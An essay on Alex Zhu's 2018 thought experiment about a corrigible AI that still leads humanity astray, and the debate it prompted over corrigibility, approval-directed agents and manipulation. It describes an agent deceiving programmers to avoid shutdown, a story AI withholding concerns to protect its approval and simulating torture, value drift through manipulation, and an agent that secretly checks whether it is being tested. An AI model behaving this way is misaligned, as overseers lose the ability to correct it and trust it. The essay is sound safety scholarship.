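# Corrigible but Misaligned: Alex Zhu's Superintelligent Messiah Thought Experiment

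## The post, its background and its story

Alex Zhu published a short post on 1 April 2018 on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the risks of AI. Zhu argued that an AI can accept correction, be open about its aims and please its operators at every step, and still lead humanity to a terrible outcome. Zhu compared such an AI to a messiah whose followers gladly do whatever he suggests.

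Zhu's target was corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to help its operators understand, correct and control it, and not to resist or undermine them when they try. An operator is the person or group whom the AI serves and who may correct it. Corrigibility appeals to designers because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people value, and an AI that lets people fix whatever they got wrong seems to make this unnecessary. In Zhu's story, people have such an AI but never see anything to fix.

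### Two definitions of corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the concept of corrigibility to the research literature in *Corrigibility*. They started from the point that an agent maximising some utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) will usually expect to do worse by that function if somebody replaces it with another. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the replacement, even when it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents that it builds.

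A small model from the same paper shows where the difficulty lies. The agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, it collects utility from its task; if somebody does, it shuts down and collects a fixed payoff c. Suppose that its honest course is worth v when nobody presses, and that under this course the button stays unpressed with probability p. Suppose also that the agent can give up an amount χ of task utility to deceive the programmers, which raises the probability of no press by δ. Deception then has the higher expected utility whenever

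δ (v − χ − c) > p χ.

With v = 10, χ = 1, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the agent prefers to deceive for any c below 7.75. If c is very high, the agent gains from a press and may do harm on purpose to provoke one. Setting c equal to the most that the agent could earn without a press removes both incentives in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all of their demands. They also distrusted the obvious fix, a penalty for manipulation. An agent that still wants to change its programmers' minds would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of manipulation does not cover.

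Researchers still work with this definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since 2015 on goals that are both corrigible and useful. It lists several reasons why developers might need to correct an AI, including a change in their own preferences after deployment, perhaps because the AI did its job and helped moral philosophers make progress. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent is possible in the off-switch game, a formal model in which a human may turn a machine off. Nayebi's agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deference to the human, keeping the switch within reach, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and the task itself.

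Zhu had a broader idea in mind, and near the top of the post he quotes a list from Christiano (2017), an essay also called *Corrigibility*. In it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the AI systems he would like to build. They would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behaviour, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, acquire resources and keep effective control of them, and make sure his AI systems kept doing all this. Christiano noted that other people mostly discussed corrigibility in connection with narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch, and that he was using the word in the broadest possible sense.

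Rohin Shah, summarising Christiano's essay in the Alignment Newsletter, found this version "quite different" from the 2015 one and preferred it. The 2015 paper requires an AI to leave its programmers' control intact, whereas Christiano's AI actively helps people, including by helping them work out what they want. It therefore helps form the preferences by which its operators will later judge it. Christiano was nonetheless optimistic. He argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help its operators make it more corrigible, since an AI with even a poor model of a person can predict that the person would want the model to improve. He described this as a broad "basin of attraction" that leads to acceptable outcomes, so designers need only get close enough.

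### Approval, and two meanings of "aligned"

The AI in Zhu's story is what Christiano calls an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its operator would rate each possible action after long reflection, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no long-term goal of its own. Christiano's broader term, act-based agent, covers any AI that serves its operator's short-term preferences, which normally include wanting the AI to stay correctable. Such an agent shuts down when the operator presses the button because the operator would want it to.

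Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, offers an everyday parallel. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex could try to win Hugh's praise by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, and the trick might well work. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction when making plans, and the imagined Hugh is appalled by this one now, whatever the real Hugh would say after being fooled. So Alex drops the plan. An approval-directed agent should reject manipulation for the same reason. It judges a plan by what the operator would think of it today, and today the operator does not want to be fooled.

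Byrnes likes the idea but sees two large gaps in it. A capable AI would weigh billions or trillions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so it has to consult a learned model of the person, which may differ from the actual person. The person may also be unable to judge a plan at all. If a plan involves exploring exotic physics to develop new nanotechnology, an operator who has never heard of the physics has no useful opinion about it. The operators in Zhu's story approve of such technology, and the post does not explain how they assess it.

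Zhu calls an AI aligned if the future it brings about is good. Six days after Zhu's post appeared, Christiano published a different definition, on which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns only motive. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, provided the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted.

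*Reframing misaligned AGI's* (Zhu, 2018), a companion piece, illustrates the gap between the two uses. It imagines a personal assistant from a completely different culture, with no innate sense of pain, empathy or love, who learned everything about human values from Wikipedia. The assistant has enormous resources and tries as hard as it can to serve its employer's values, but it may still take steps that the employer would consider catastrophic. Zhu considers this a misaligned AI. By Christiano's definition it looks more like an aligned AI that is bad at its job, and Zhu acknowledged in the comments that the two notions differ. "Corrigible but misaligned" therefore describes, without contradiction, an AI that wants to help and can be corrected, but whose help turns out very badly.

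### Where the post came from

Zhu published four short posts at the same time. A LessWrong curator had trouble choosing which one to feature and picked *Reframing misaligned AGI's*. The curator also worried that simple stories can spread through a difficult field because they are easy to read, even when they mislead.

The post was published on the closing date for the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the competition, received 37 entries and divided $15,000 among five winners. Zhu took the fifth prize, $1,000, for a set of LessWrong posts. The organisers praised the posts' framing of several alignment problems and the amount of good discussion that followed. Their announcement links to *Reframing misaligned AGI's* and to *My take on agent foundations*, in which Zhu writes about "metaphilosophical competence", roughly the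 ability to reason about hard questions, including those about values, well enough to avoid lasting errors.

### The messiah

The post begins by imagining an extraordinarily wise and charismatic man who comes into contact with a group of people. He is trying to help them, and they all know it. He listens to their criticism and makes an honest effort to improve. He tells them what he intends and what future he hopes for. He understands who they are and what they want better than they could alone, guides their lives in directions they themselves consider better, protects them, and helps them get the resources they want. He never has to forbid anything, because they want so strongly to follow him.

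Zhu then adds that the messiah might also think it a good idea for his followers to drink cyanide together, or to murder some pregnant actresses, and that they might happily comply. The details recall the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978 and the Manson murders of 1969. Those events show how far people will go for a leader they trust. They do not show that a leader of the kind Zhu describes would do the same, because neither Jim Jones nor Charles Manson was candid and self-improving like the figure in Zhu's sketch, and armed guards stood by at Jonestown.

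Nearly every item on Christiano's list has a counterpart in the portrait, though effective control is doubtful. The followers could presumably tell the messiah to stop, and he would presumably listen, but it never occurs to them to try. An early commenter pointed out that the post had originally quoted Christiano's list without the words "help me", which made it seem that the AI, rather than its operator, should remain informed and in control. Zhu restored the words and replied that the change made no difference to the argument. His reply is reasonable if control means that nobody obstructs the operator, but much weaker if it means that the operator still makes decisions that the AI did not suggest.

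### The AI that everyone approved of

The main story opens in a world close to destroying itself. A "ragtag team of hippie-philosopher-AI-researchers" finishes a corrigible AI just in time. The AI tries its hardest to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It proposes a strategy that ends the world's conflicts, and it builds nanotechnology that cures disease, ends hunger, extends life without limit and lets people upload their minds to live on as software in a virtual world. The public hails it as a saviour. Some people are reluctant to upload, but they see their uploaded friends living much as before, only more richly, and change their minds. Before long, 90% of humanity has uploaded.

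The new inhabitants ask the AI to make the virtual world wonderful. It lets them exchange knowledge and skills instantly, raise their intelligence as far as they like, and reach states of mind that no human has experienced, up to the highest forms of Buddhist enlightenment. A few years later, they have all decided to spend eternity as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones, in perfect tranquillity. The story doesn't mention any force or lying.

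Back on the physical Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are suffering and asks a personal AI, which everyone has as a safeguard against oppression, whether anything can be done. The AI takes a moment to recall that some humans used to care about this. It says it could upload the animals, but that would take computing power which now keeps the humans in bliss. The philosopher asks whether one human gets any say in how the computing power is used. The AI answers that the philosopher has a small personal share, which could go towards euthanising all the animals. The philosopher objects that a share big enough for one person's bliss should be big enough to upload them. It is not, because the uploaded humans asked the AI to meld their minds together, and melded minds need far less computing power per person to keep happy.

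The philosopher then turns from resources to values, suggesting that these people would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it, and would have done something before retiring to their thrones. The AI agrees, but says they never got around to it. It won't raise the matter with them now, because they would strongly disapprove of any disturbance and their contentment earns it a great deal of approval. The philosopher objects that an AI that really served their values would disturb them. The AI checks and agrees, then explains that its makers built it to optimise for people's approval rather than their values.

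(Whether an approval-directed agent would guard its supply of approval in this way became the main dispute in the comments.)

The most important speech in the story explains how the operators let this happen even though the AI was supposed to be corrigible. The AI intended only for people to become more fulfilled in ways that they would continually endorse, and the operators knew this and were content with it. It did not foresee the result far in advance. Because it had already helped them so much, they trusted its judgement at every step, and their trust made it comfortable trusting its own. No one ever checks a step against a standard that earlier steps have not already shaped. Openness is of little use here either, because the AI could disclose only what it knew, and it did not know where the steps would lead.

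The philosopher gives up and asks whether there is anything left to do for the animals. There is, because the AI is gathering matter from across the universe and turning it into computing hardware, and one day even a single person's small share will be enough. The philosopher agrees to wait and asks to be uploaded afterwards. In the last sentence, the animals are saved, the philosopher is uploaded, and the AI simulates the torture of sentient beings quintillions of times over to learn what will best prolong the humans' bliss.

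Up to that sentence, the damage is a long delay in helping some animals. The simulations are a far worse moral disaster, and the only people who might have stopped them by disapproving do not want to hear about anything. The story's premise is also hardest to accept here. Christiano's AI is supposed to keep its operators informed, spare them unpleasant surprises, and estimate what they would say about an action after thinking it over at length. It is hard to believe that its builders would have rated the simulations highly if they had been told of the torture and given time to think. A defender of corrigibility can reply that the AI stopped being corrigible before the end, perhaps when it began to treat a wish for peace and quiet as permission for everything else. The story does not show when this happens, and its characters would not have noticed.

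Zhu did not expect events to go quite as they do in the story. In the current version of the post, Zhu thinks that a corrigible superintelligence would not lead people to anything like the cyanide, would substantially improve the human condition and would avoid killing everyone. Zhu fears "astronomical moral waste", the loss when humanity survives but its future is far worse than it could have been. Zhu told a commenter that such a future would be about as bad as extinction, and acknowledged that this view is probably unusual. Readers who do not share it may find the lotus thrones disappointing, or even pleasant, though the last line is harder to dismiss.

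Zhu added these reassurances after publishing the post because one commenter had, as Zhu understood it, read it as predicting that a corrigible AI might turn on its operators and kill them. Zhu changed the title in the same round of edits. Zhu also withdrew, in a visible note, a claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Zhu ends the post by acknowledging a moderate chance of having misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility or by act-based agents, and asks for correction if so.

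## Does seeking approval lead to manipulation?

After the story, Zhu asks whether a corrigible AI would want to corrupt its operators, whether it could, and whether an AI that did so would still count as corrigible. He uses "corrupt" to mean damaging people's values or their ability to reason about those values. Most of the argument took place in the comments, where Zhu debated Christiano and two other regular writers on AI risk, Wei Dai and Ryan Carey. Zhu edited the post during the debate, so some of their objections concern claims that are no longer in it.

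### Would the AI want to corrupt its operators?

Zhu's first answer was yes. He wrote that an AI that optimises for approval rather than human values has an incentive to turn people into "yes-men", because people who like everything are easy to please.

Christiano replied that this gets the agent wrong. Write f(a) for the rating that the operator, as they are now, would give to action a if the AI showed it to them before doing it. The AI can't be sure of the rating, so it works with its expectation E[f(a)] and picks

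a* = argmaxₐ E[f(a)],

which means the action whose expected rating is highest. The incentive to create yes-men belongs to a different agent. Write g(a) for all the approval that the AI will receive after it has carried out a. An agent that maximises E[g(a)] gains whenever it makes the operator easier to please. Suppose that some action would make the operator adore whatever the AI does from then on. Today's operator hates the idea and rates it 5 out of 100, although it would bring in ratings of 100 for ever after. An agent that maximises g takes the action. One that maximises f rejects it, because the change in the operator comes too late to affect the rating.

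The AI in Zhu's story talks as if it were maximising g when it protects the approval it gets from the humans' bliss. Its other excuse, that the humans would disapprove of an interruption, is one that Christiano's agent could also give.

Christiano allowed that training might produce "optimization daemons", parts of a system that pursue goals of their own, but he regarded this as a separate problem. Zhu worries about it in a comment in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, which describes an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on corrigible behaviour and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether its overseers are still testing it. Unlike the messiah, who is supposed to be sincere, that agent is deceiving its overseers.

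Carey also doubted the yes-men claim, at least for an agent that is act-based or broadly uncertain about what people value. Zhu dropped the claim, but he was less persuaded by the appeal to uncertainty. He thought that knowing an AI is uncertain in the right way amounts to knowing that it is metaphilosophically competent, and nobody knows how to establish that.

Zhu replaced the yes-men with a vaguer claim, that the AI would still push human behaviour in some undesirable direction, because high approval in the present leaves "a huge number of variables unconstrained". He could imagine a corrigible AI with the values of an ISIS suicide bomber that pleases its operator with every suggestion and eventually turns the operator into a suicide bomber, though he didn't think this would work on everybody. If the operator's present approval doesn't determine where the suggestions lead, something else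 must. Zhu guessed that it might be future approval after all, or the AI's own theory of what the operator would value on reflection, and he trusted neither.

Christiano could not see what was unconstrained, because "Choose the action with the highest expected f" is a complete instruction that leaves the AI no freedom. Training might go wrong and produce a system that maximises some other quantity, but he expected that quantity to be totally alien and saw no particular reason for it to be either of Zhu's two candidates. Zhu came to agree about the candidates. He then restated his point that many different systems could try as hard as possible to maximise the same thing, and all appear to succeed, while their methods led to vastly different and mostly bad outcomes. He added that a person who follows a long series of suggestions, enthusiastically endorsing each one, could end up almost anywhere.

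In an invented example, an operator asks an AI every week how to worry less, and the AI considers three replies. The operator's concern for animals starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reply | Expected approval now | Weekly effect on concern for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercises | 90.0 | 0 |
| A course in accepting things as they are | 90.2 | −2 |
| An evening at an animal shelter | 90.1 | +1 |

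Christiano is right that the rule settles the choice, and the AI recommends the course. If it does so every week and the ratings don't change, the operator's concern for animals reaches zero after 25 weeks, although the AI never aimed for that and the operator never considered it. A second AI trained on the same ratings might overestimate the shelter's rating by a fifth of a point and recommend the shelter every week instead. Its operator's concern ends at 75. Anyone comparing the two systems by approval scores would judge them equally good. Zhu therefore has a point too, because the ratings hardly depend on what Zhu cares about, but "unconstrained" is a poor word for this, since the ratings still determine what the AI does.

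The same numbers also support Christiano's position. Because the replies' scores are so close, even a very mild preference the operator has about their own values can change the outcome. Suppose the AI mentions that the course tends to make people care less about animals, and the operator deducts 0.2 points for that. The course then falls to 90.0, below the shelter. For the drift to continue, the operator must be indifferent to it or the AI must fail to mention it, and a corrigible AI would fail to mention it only if it did not foresee the effect or did not realise it mattered.

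Zhu tried to define the ability this requires. He called an AI "high-impact calibrated" with respect to an agent if it correctly recognises which actions the agent would consider high-impact, given the agent's values. Christiano thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very clever in some ways and implausibly dumb in others. He argued that an AI needs little philosophical skill to notice that a binding commitment covering all of one's future behaviour is a big deal, even if it needs a lot to work out which commitments are good. This is a strong objection to the story as written, because spending eternity on a lotus throne is about as binding as a commitment can be, and an AI of even modest judgement would have asked people to think about it first. The objection is weaker against a loss of two points a week, because no single week looks like a big deal.

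Byrnes describes a more worrying source of drift in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also takes pride in respecting their preferences and norms. It would never force bliss on anyone, but it might gradually and unintentionally shift the norms until people welcomed bliss. Byrnes fears that the desire for pleasure would eventually prevail, because it would stay fixed while the norms changed. In the weekly example, such an AI would have a reason to prefer the same reply every time, so small effects would add up instead of cancelling out. A pure approval-directed agent has no such second motive, but Byrnes thinks a useful AI will need some desires about how the future turns out.

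Zhu attributed the disagreement to differing views of how well people reflect. He told Christiano that if he thought human reflection were robust, he would expect an AI that continuously sought approval to leave few important variables open and to lead to very good outcomes by default.

### Could it, and could anyone stop it?

Zhu argues that the corrigible AI would be able to corrupt people, and that anyone who would be scared of manipulation by a hostile superintelligence should be scared of this too. The AI might manipulate people far more subtly than in the story, for instance by exploiting philosophical confusions they don't know they have. The comparison is a little unfair, since a corrigible AI doesn't search for the most effective manipulation as a hostile one does, though the drift in the weekly example takes no skill.

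At first Zhu could think of only one robust protection, a formal guarantee that the AI was metaphilosophically competent. Carey asked why that should be the only one, and suggested that designers might limit the AI's capabilities, confine it to a narrow domain, or make it deeply uncertain about where the human's approval mechanism is, so that it could not easily tamper with it. Carey also mentioned quantilising, in which an AI ranks a pool of ordinary actions and picks at random from the best few per cent instead of always taking the top one. Carey did not think any of these clearly worked, but none seemed clearly impossible either, especially if the AI was not much more capable than its operators.

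If a quantiliser chose at random from the three replies in the table, the operator's concern for animals would fall by an average of a third of a point per week, to about 42 after 25 weeks. The strict maximiser would have brought it to zero by then. Average approval would be only a tenth of a point lower with the quantiliser. Random choice slows the drift here because the replies move the operator's concern in different directions. It wouldn't slow the drift if nearly all the popular replies moved that concern the same way, as they might when everyone is asking for peace of mind.

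Zhu called this the comment's biggest effect on his thinking and rewrote the end of the post. He now says he would feel much better about an AI whose abilities people could usefully limit and confine to narrow domains, and that the outcome would then depend mostly on the operator's competence. He still had trouble imagining an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible and surpassed them at engineering or global strategy, yet was no better than they are at persuasion and did not corrupt them. This difficulty is real, because an AI needs a good model of its operator to predict what they would approve of, and the same model helps it predict what would change their mind. A narrow engineering system needs a much less detailed model of its operator, but it can't do most of what the AI in the story does.

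Carey's other objection was that a corrigible messiah might poison a few followers with cyanide, but would stop when the others found out and told him to. He might in principle poison everybody at once and leave nobody to object, but a messiah who believes he is doing good has no reason to hide the poison beforehand, so somebody should notice it. Carey concluded that people would be in a pretty good position with an AI that was corrigible, only slightly smarter than they are, and informative about its plans. Zhu agreed with all of this, and also agreed that corrigibility helps a great deal with the more ordinary ways AI might destroy humanity.

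The objection works well against the poison example, because people can see the deaths and nearly everyone would object to them, but less well against the lotus thrones, where the operators like what they see. Carey accepted that much, and summarized the revised post as a warning that people controlling a very powerful tool could drive themselves into a "suboptimal fixed point" through a lack of philosophical sophistication. A fixed point is a state that reproduces itself once reached, as when people on the thrones approve of staying there.

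*Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, a later paper by Carey and Tom Everitt, makes explicit what the operator must do. According to a comment under *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, it argues that designers should aim for "shutdown instructability" rather than corrigibility. The AI must obey an instruction to shut down, and it must be cautious, which rules out activities it could not safely stop, such as juggling dynamite. Traditional corrigibility would also forbid the AI to manipulate the human. Carey and Everitt instead require the human to stay vigilant, which means giving the shutdown instruction whenever they are in danger. This avoids having to define manipulation, and it explains what goes wrong in Zhu's story. The AI would presumably obey, but its operators are no longer vigilant, so safety is no longer guaranteed. How to keep people vigilant when an AI has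 been right and kind for years remains unsolved.

### Would a manipulative AI still be corrigible?

Both the 2015 definition and ordinary usage suggest that an AI which manipulates its operators is not corrigible. Zhu disagrees because he does not believe that manipulation is a natural category. People can learn to recognise a natural category such as gold from examples, whereas whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. Zhu points out that people often influence one another subtly while honestly believing they are only being helpful, and an onlooker may call the same behaviour manipulative. An AI could likewise manipulate people while being completely open with them and sincerely thinking it was helping.

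Christiano replied that what the AI is optimising matters, not whether it is sincere. If it chooses its behaviour for the effect on its operator, he considered that "practically the central case" of what corrigibility should rule out. Otherwise, he no longer understood what the problem was supposed to be, unless it was simply that people end up worse off when they get what they want in the short term.

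Zhu answered with the example of an infant in the wilderness. He said that if somebody told him to keep the child alive without optimising for any other effect on it, he would not know how to proceed, since almost everything one does for a child also shapes it. Christiano thought the instruction was clear enough and meant choosing whatever gives the child the best chance of survival. Dai pointed out that following this instruction would very likely lead to manipulation, unless the AI deliberately ruled manipulation out.

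In Dai's own example, an adult user asks an AI for help in surviving. Among other things, the AI converts the user to a religion, because a church would provide a support group and so improve the user's chances. An overseer in the system has to judge whether this is acceptable. Since no objective standard separates manipulation from education, the overseer must rely on their own view or on a guess at the user's. The overseer may regard religious instruction as ordinary education, or wrongly suppose that the user does. The AI then manipulates the user even though it is, in a reasonable sense, trying to help.

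Dai suggested calling this a failure of corrigibility, and asked why Zhu preferred "corrigible but misaligned". One commenter compared it with simpler cases in which an AI disconnects its own shutdown button. The AI is not incorrigible if a person asked it to do that, but it is if the person only asked it to keep them safe. The religious conversion is harder to classify, because it interferes with the user's ability to think about the AI but leaves every physical control intact. The commenter wondered whether the question was "fundamentally ill-defined".

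If Dai is right that the messiah was never corrigible, corrigibility may still be enough for a good outcome, but a corrigible AI is much harder to build than an obedient one with an off-switch, because the builders must also make sure it doesn't manipulate people. As Zhu uses the term, corrigibility is easier to achieve but guarantees less. Dai's usage fits the earlier definitions better, but it makes Christiano's basin of attraction harder to defend, because an AI can't reliably help improve its own corrigibility if neither it nor its operators can tell which kinds of influence to remove.

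According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but there is far less agreement about how to tell whether a given influence is manipulative. The dispute is sharpest over nudges, the subtle, non-coercive influences that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended for steering people towards better choices.

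The indifference view, a philosophical account from Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives a definite answer in Dai's case. It holds that an influence is manipulative when the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the person being influenced. The influencer need not intend harm, or have any intentions at all, which makes the account easy to apply to machines. (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise focuses on AI systems that manipulate without any human intending it.) Dai's AI chose the religion because churchgoers live longer, without regard to whether the religion is true, so on this view it was manipulative, however sincere it was. But an approval-directed agent chooses everything it says by expected approval, so the view would make nearly all of its advice suspect, except where the operator approves of a reply because it reveals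 good reasons.

Another approach is to judge an influence by its result. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that explanation seems to differ from manipulation only in leaving people with a better understanding of their situation. He adds that understanding is hard to measure, and that an AI rewarded for producing it is aiming at a particular state of mind. Armstrong calls this rewarding the AI for manipulation, though he notes that people usually judge manipulation by its means, not its outcome. A reader objected that by this standard every teacher would be a manipulator, and that teachers can measure understanding well enough. The discussion then turned to religious groups that regard secular schooling as indoctrination and would presumably still object to it even if they accepted the exam results.

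Teaching is also a problem for Christiano's test. The test handles the religious conversion easily because the AI set out to change what the user believed, but a good teacher does that too. Byrnes considers an AI that supplies relevant information and has no stake in what people end up wanting, and finds a lot to like in the idea, but rejects it. Byrnes thinks the most important job for advanced AI is to discover surprising truths and explain them, and nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. An AI doing that job has to notice confusion and plan how to clear it up. Changing people's beliefs can also change their desires, as someone who learns how farms treat pigs might stop wanting bacon, so it is hard to let the AI aim at beliefs while keeping it indifferent to desires.

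The alignment researcher Max Harms has proposed a stopgap that penalises the AI for any change in the human's values, compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the drawback is greater than that, because plain facts can change what people want.

Byrnes suspects that no precise definition of manipulation exists, or at least none useful to engineers. People tend to say "counsel" when they like an interaction and "manipulation" when they don't. They also imagine that a person's choices begin with free will, and feel that a manipulator has taken its place as the source. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. This intuition works tolerably well between humans, who have limited insight into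 one another. But an AI that could trace Ahmed's deepest wishes back to his biology and surroundings would find no point at which outside influence begins. Byrnes's fallback is an AI that learns which conversations people consider good and has only those. That is very nearly an approval-directed agent, and Byrnes worries that people's sense of a good conversation can shift over time.

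## Whose judgement and whose values count?

If nobody can say exactly where manipulation begins, a lot depends on how well the operators can judge what an AI tells them. Zhu sets two conditions for a good outcome. The operators must be metaphilosophically competent enough that someone could safely multiply their power a quadrillion times, and the AI must not corrupt their values or that competence. Otherwise, he thinks people will probably lock in the wrong values permanently. He was unsure whether anyone alive is competent enough, and he doubted that a corrigible AI would avoid corrupting its operators even if it tried.

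Carey thought that with a corrigible AI only moderately smarter than people, the operators' competence matters most. Such an AI defers to them, so they have to avoid giving it a catastrophic order. Its designers have to trust the operators' philosophical judgement rather than the AI's, as they would if they built it to act on its own view of what is good. Carey considered this a substantial improvement, partly because the operators' power might grow by far less than Zhu's enormous factor. Carey advised using such an AI to stabilise the world first, doing the hard philosophy ourselves, and only then thinking about programming an AI to carry out the conclusions. Zhu agreed with all of this. The people in his story take the first step, since their AI ends the world's conflicts almost at once, but they then ask for bliss without doing the philosophy.

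### Who could handle the power?

In another of his four posts, Zhu imagines a button that makes one named person a quadrillion times more powerful, with faster thought, greater intelligence and enough resources to overpower everyone else. He worries that the person might fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that takes them an enormous or even infinite time to abandon, or might do something irreversible, such as committing genocide or building a superintelligence without appreciating the danger. A metaphilosophically competent person would be good at avoiding both.

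Dai found the name "metaphilosophy" confusing, because it normally means the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. Zhu agreed that he was using it for a mixture of rationality and skill at philosophy, and suspected that enough of any one of these abilities brings the others. Dai wasn't convinced, because someone might discover a method for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently, or work out what rationality requires but feel no motivation to act on it. An operator could likewise understand why it is unwise to settle the future in a hurry and still do it.

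Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 people, given all that power, would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe. He held this view weakly and said the true number might be below ten, or zero. Christiano couldn't see how the number could be so low. He thought more than 1% of people would let the world continue its present course of discussion and argument, and use their power for safe and easy improvements such as preventing nuclear war. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so 1% is 76 million, and the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 700,000.

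Christiano also asked what makes the present situation safer. He suggested that good ideas might win in open competition, or that each generation might escape some of its parents' errors. Whatever the mechanism, he expected more than a tenth of people to believe in it and use their power to preserve it, for instance by letting people who disagree compete, or by raising a new generation in safety and handing power over to it. Zhu replied that if about 100 people passed the bar, empowering the hundredth would probably be better than the status quo, which he was also pessimistic about. The only advantage he saw in waiting was that whoever eventually got the power would start with a better understanding of philosophy, because the field would have developed further. He expected disaster if the power went to someone much further down the ranking. If any religious leader received it, he thought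 the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever.

Part of the gap arises because Christiano counts people who would intend to leave the discussion alone, while Zhu counts people whose rule would turn out well in the long run. Someone with good intentions could still step in when the discussion reaches a conclusion they hate. But the gap between 76 million and 100 is large, and Zhu offers intuition rather than an argument for so small a number. One commenter thought the number would depend heavily on details, such as whether the new ruler first heard a five-minute lecture on locking in values, or whether the button for finding out what they would think after more reflection was easier to see than the one for turning everything into their favourite thing. Zhu didn't expect the lecture to help, remarking that people had already tried five-minute lectures on the dangers of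 superintelligence.

Another reader asked how anybody could tell an epistemic pit from a correct conclusion, since both are hard to argue people out of. Someone who went back to 1600 to argue against slavery would have seemed plainly mistaken. Zhu had no test to offer, and said he wanted sound metaphilosophical principles for exactly this purpose. He also said he thinks Buddhist enlightenment teaches people something true about the world, so nearly everyone who ever lived has been in an epistemic pit for lack of it. By that measure, the people on the lotus thrones forgot about the animals even after escaping one of the deepest pits there is.

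### Is this a problem about AI?

Christiano's main complaint was that Zhu's story had little to do with AI. A civilisation that never built AI could gradually acquire the same technologies, become smarter, give itself whatever it wanted in the short term and close off its better options by accident. He also asked why people who were smarter than us, had far more time to think and had all of one another's knowledge would choose so much worse than we would. Zhu answered that they would if they had started out less competent than us, or if the AI had damaged their competence. This fits his two conditions, but the story never shows which of them failed.

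Zhu responded to the charge that AI was irrelevant by describing how he thinks humanity changes its mind. Good ideas reach reasonable people, some powerful people listen to them, other powerful people listen to those, and everyone else roughly copies the powerful. An AI could make one group so much stronger than the rest that it no longer needs to listen to anybody, and if that group ignores reasonable people, the world might never become reasonable. His example was a world controlled by ISIS. He accepted that this could happen without AI, and expected it by default if one group with one ideology gained decisive control. If humanity could avoid that, he was much more optimistic that philosophical progress would spread.

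Christiano answered that he uses "alignment" more narrowly, excluding difficulties that would exist with or without AI. He thought AI might make things worse by speeding up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up deliberation, but he regarded this as a separate problem that needs separate solutions.

Dai questioned whether the two problems could be separated, because the method that makes an AI safe may also determine what it is good at. Dai's example was iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's own proposal for training AI. A person works with many copies of the current AI to answer questions that neither could answer alone, a new AI learns to imitate the team, and the cycle repeats. If this method helped more with engineering than with ethics, each success in alignment would widen the gap between what people can do and what they understand. Designers would then have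 to solve both problems together, unless they had a separate remedy strong enough to overcome the effect.

Dai's point seems to me the best answer to the scope objection, because it concerns a choice that alignment researchers make themselves. Zhu's point about power is also important, but a researcher could accept it completely and still leave the problem to people who work on politics.

### The valet and the billionaire

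Nine days after Zhu's post, Armstrong (2018) asked in *The limits of corrigibility* what it would mean to keep an operator in control when the operator doesn't quite know what he wants. In his example, an ageing billionaire writing his will asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would bring a representative selection or, better still, ask what the billionaire wants to judge by and choose pictures accordingly.

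Then Armstrong makes the case harder. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? What if only a manipulative conversation would get him to admit it? Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, the man as he was, or the man he imagines he was, and each might leave the money to somebody different.

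In another version, the billionaire wants to give to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes one good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, animals, health, or people close to home. Any of these would fit what the billionaire currently believes, but each would lead him to different values as a donor.

Armstrong concluded that a list of forbidden methods is not enough, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation would never need to use them. Designers would have to judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with where they ought to have ended up. But that requires knowing the person's true values, or at least a range of acceptable ones, and an AI that knew those could simply pursue them. In this view, corrigibility over the long term is part of the problem of learning human values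 and can't replace it. Armstrong still saw a use for weaker forms of corrigibility as "training wheels" while people use AI advisers to work out what they value.

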